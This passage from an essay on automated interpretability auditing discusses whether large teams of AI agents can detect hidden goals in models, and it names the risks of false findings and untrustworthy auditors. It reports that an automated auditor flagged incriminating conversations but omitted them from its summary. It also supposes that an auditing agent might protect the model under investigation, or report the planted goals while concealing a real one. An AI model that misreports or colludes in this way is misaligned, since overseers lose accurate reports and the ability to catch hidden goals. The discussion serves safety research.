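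There is some evidence that this works. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents roughly tripled their success rate in the reward-model game, though they still failed more often than not. These agents were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what automated researchers will be able to do. Nanda exempts automated research from his pessimism because he doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of years' worth of expert research inside a data centre would produce. He thinks research on that scale is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence.

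More labour would also reduce the problem of non-identifiability, but not remove it. If two explanations predict different results for some experiment, a large team of agents is much more likely to find that experiment. More agents won't help if the explanations agree on every intervention that anyone can run. In that case, the difference between them may not matter in practice, unless it would show up only in a situation too dangerous to create.

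Scale can also produce more false findings. If 1,000 agents each test 100 hypotheses about a model's motives, and 1% of the false ones pass by chance, the agents could report up to 1,000 motives that don't exist, each with a plausible explanation and supporting examples. Setting thresholds in advance and running the same search on models without the motive would remove many of these. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a long, fluent report from an automated team could easily create such confidence. Summarizing the findings can also omit important evidence. In the audit of the overt saboteurs, the automated auditor flagged the incriminating conversations but left them out of its summary.

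More labour can't supply confirmed examples of goals that arose by themselves. Agents can plant more goals and hide them better, which would test detectors much harder than today's sets of 13 or 56 models do. They could also train models in ways that might produce hidden goals naturally, but confirming that a goal had developed would be as circular for them as for human researchers. Real incidents might help, because a model taking unusual steps towards an outcome, despite their drawbacks, would be evidence of a goal that doesn't come from a detector.

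The agents would also have motives. Cooney and colleagues note that using a language model as a judge assumes that the judge is trustworthy, and this assumption becomes much bigger when models design the experiments, run them and write up the results. A copy of the model under investigation might share its blind spots or have a reason to protect it. Developers can partly check for this by giving the agents some models with planted goals to investigate and counting how many they report. However, an agent that recognised the planted cases could report all of them and still withhold a real one.
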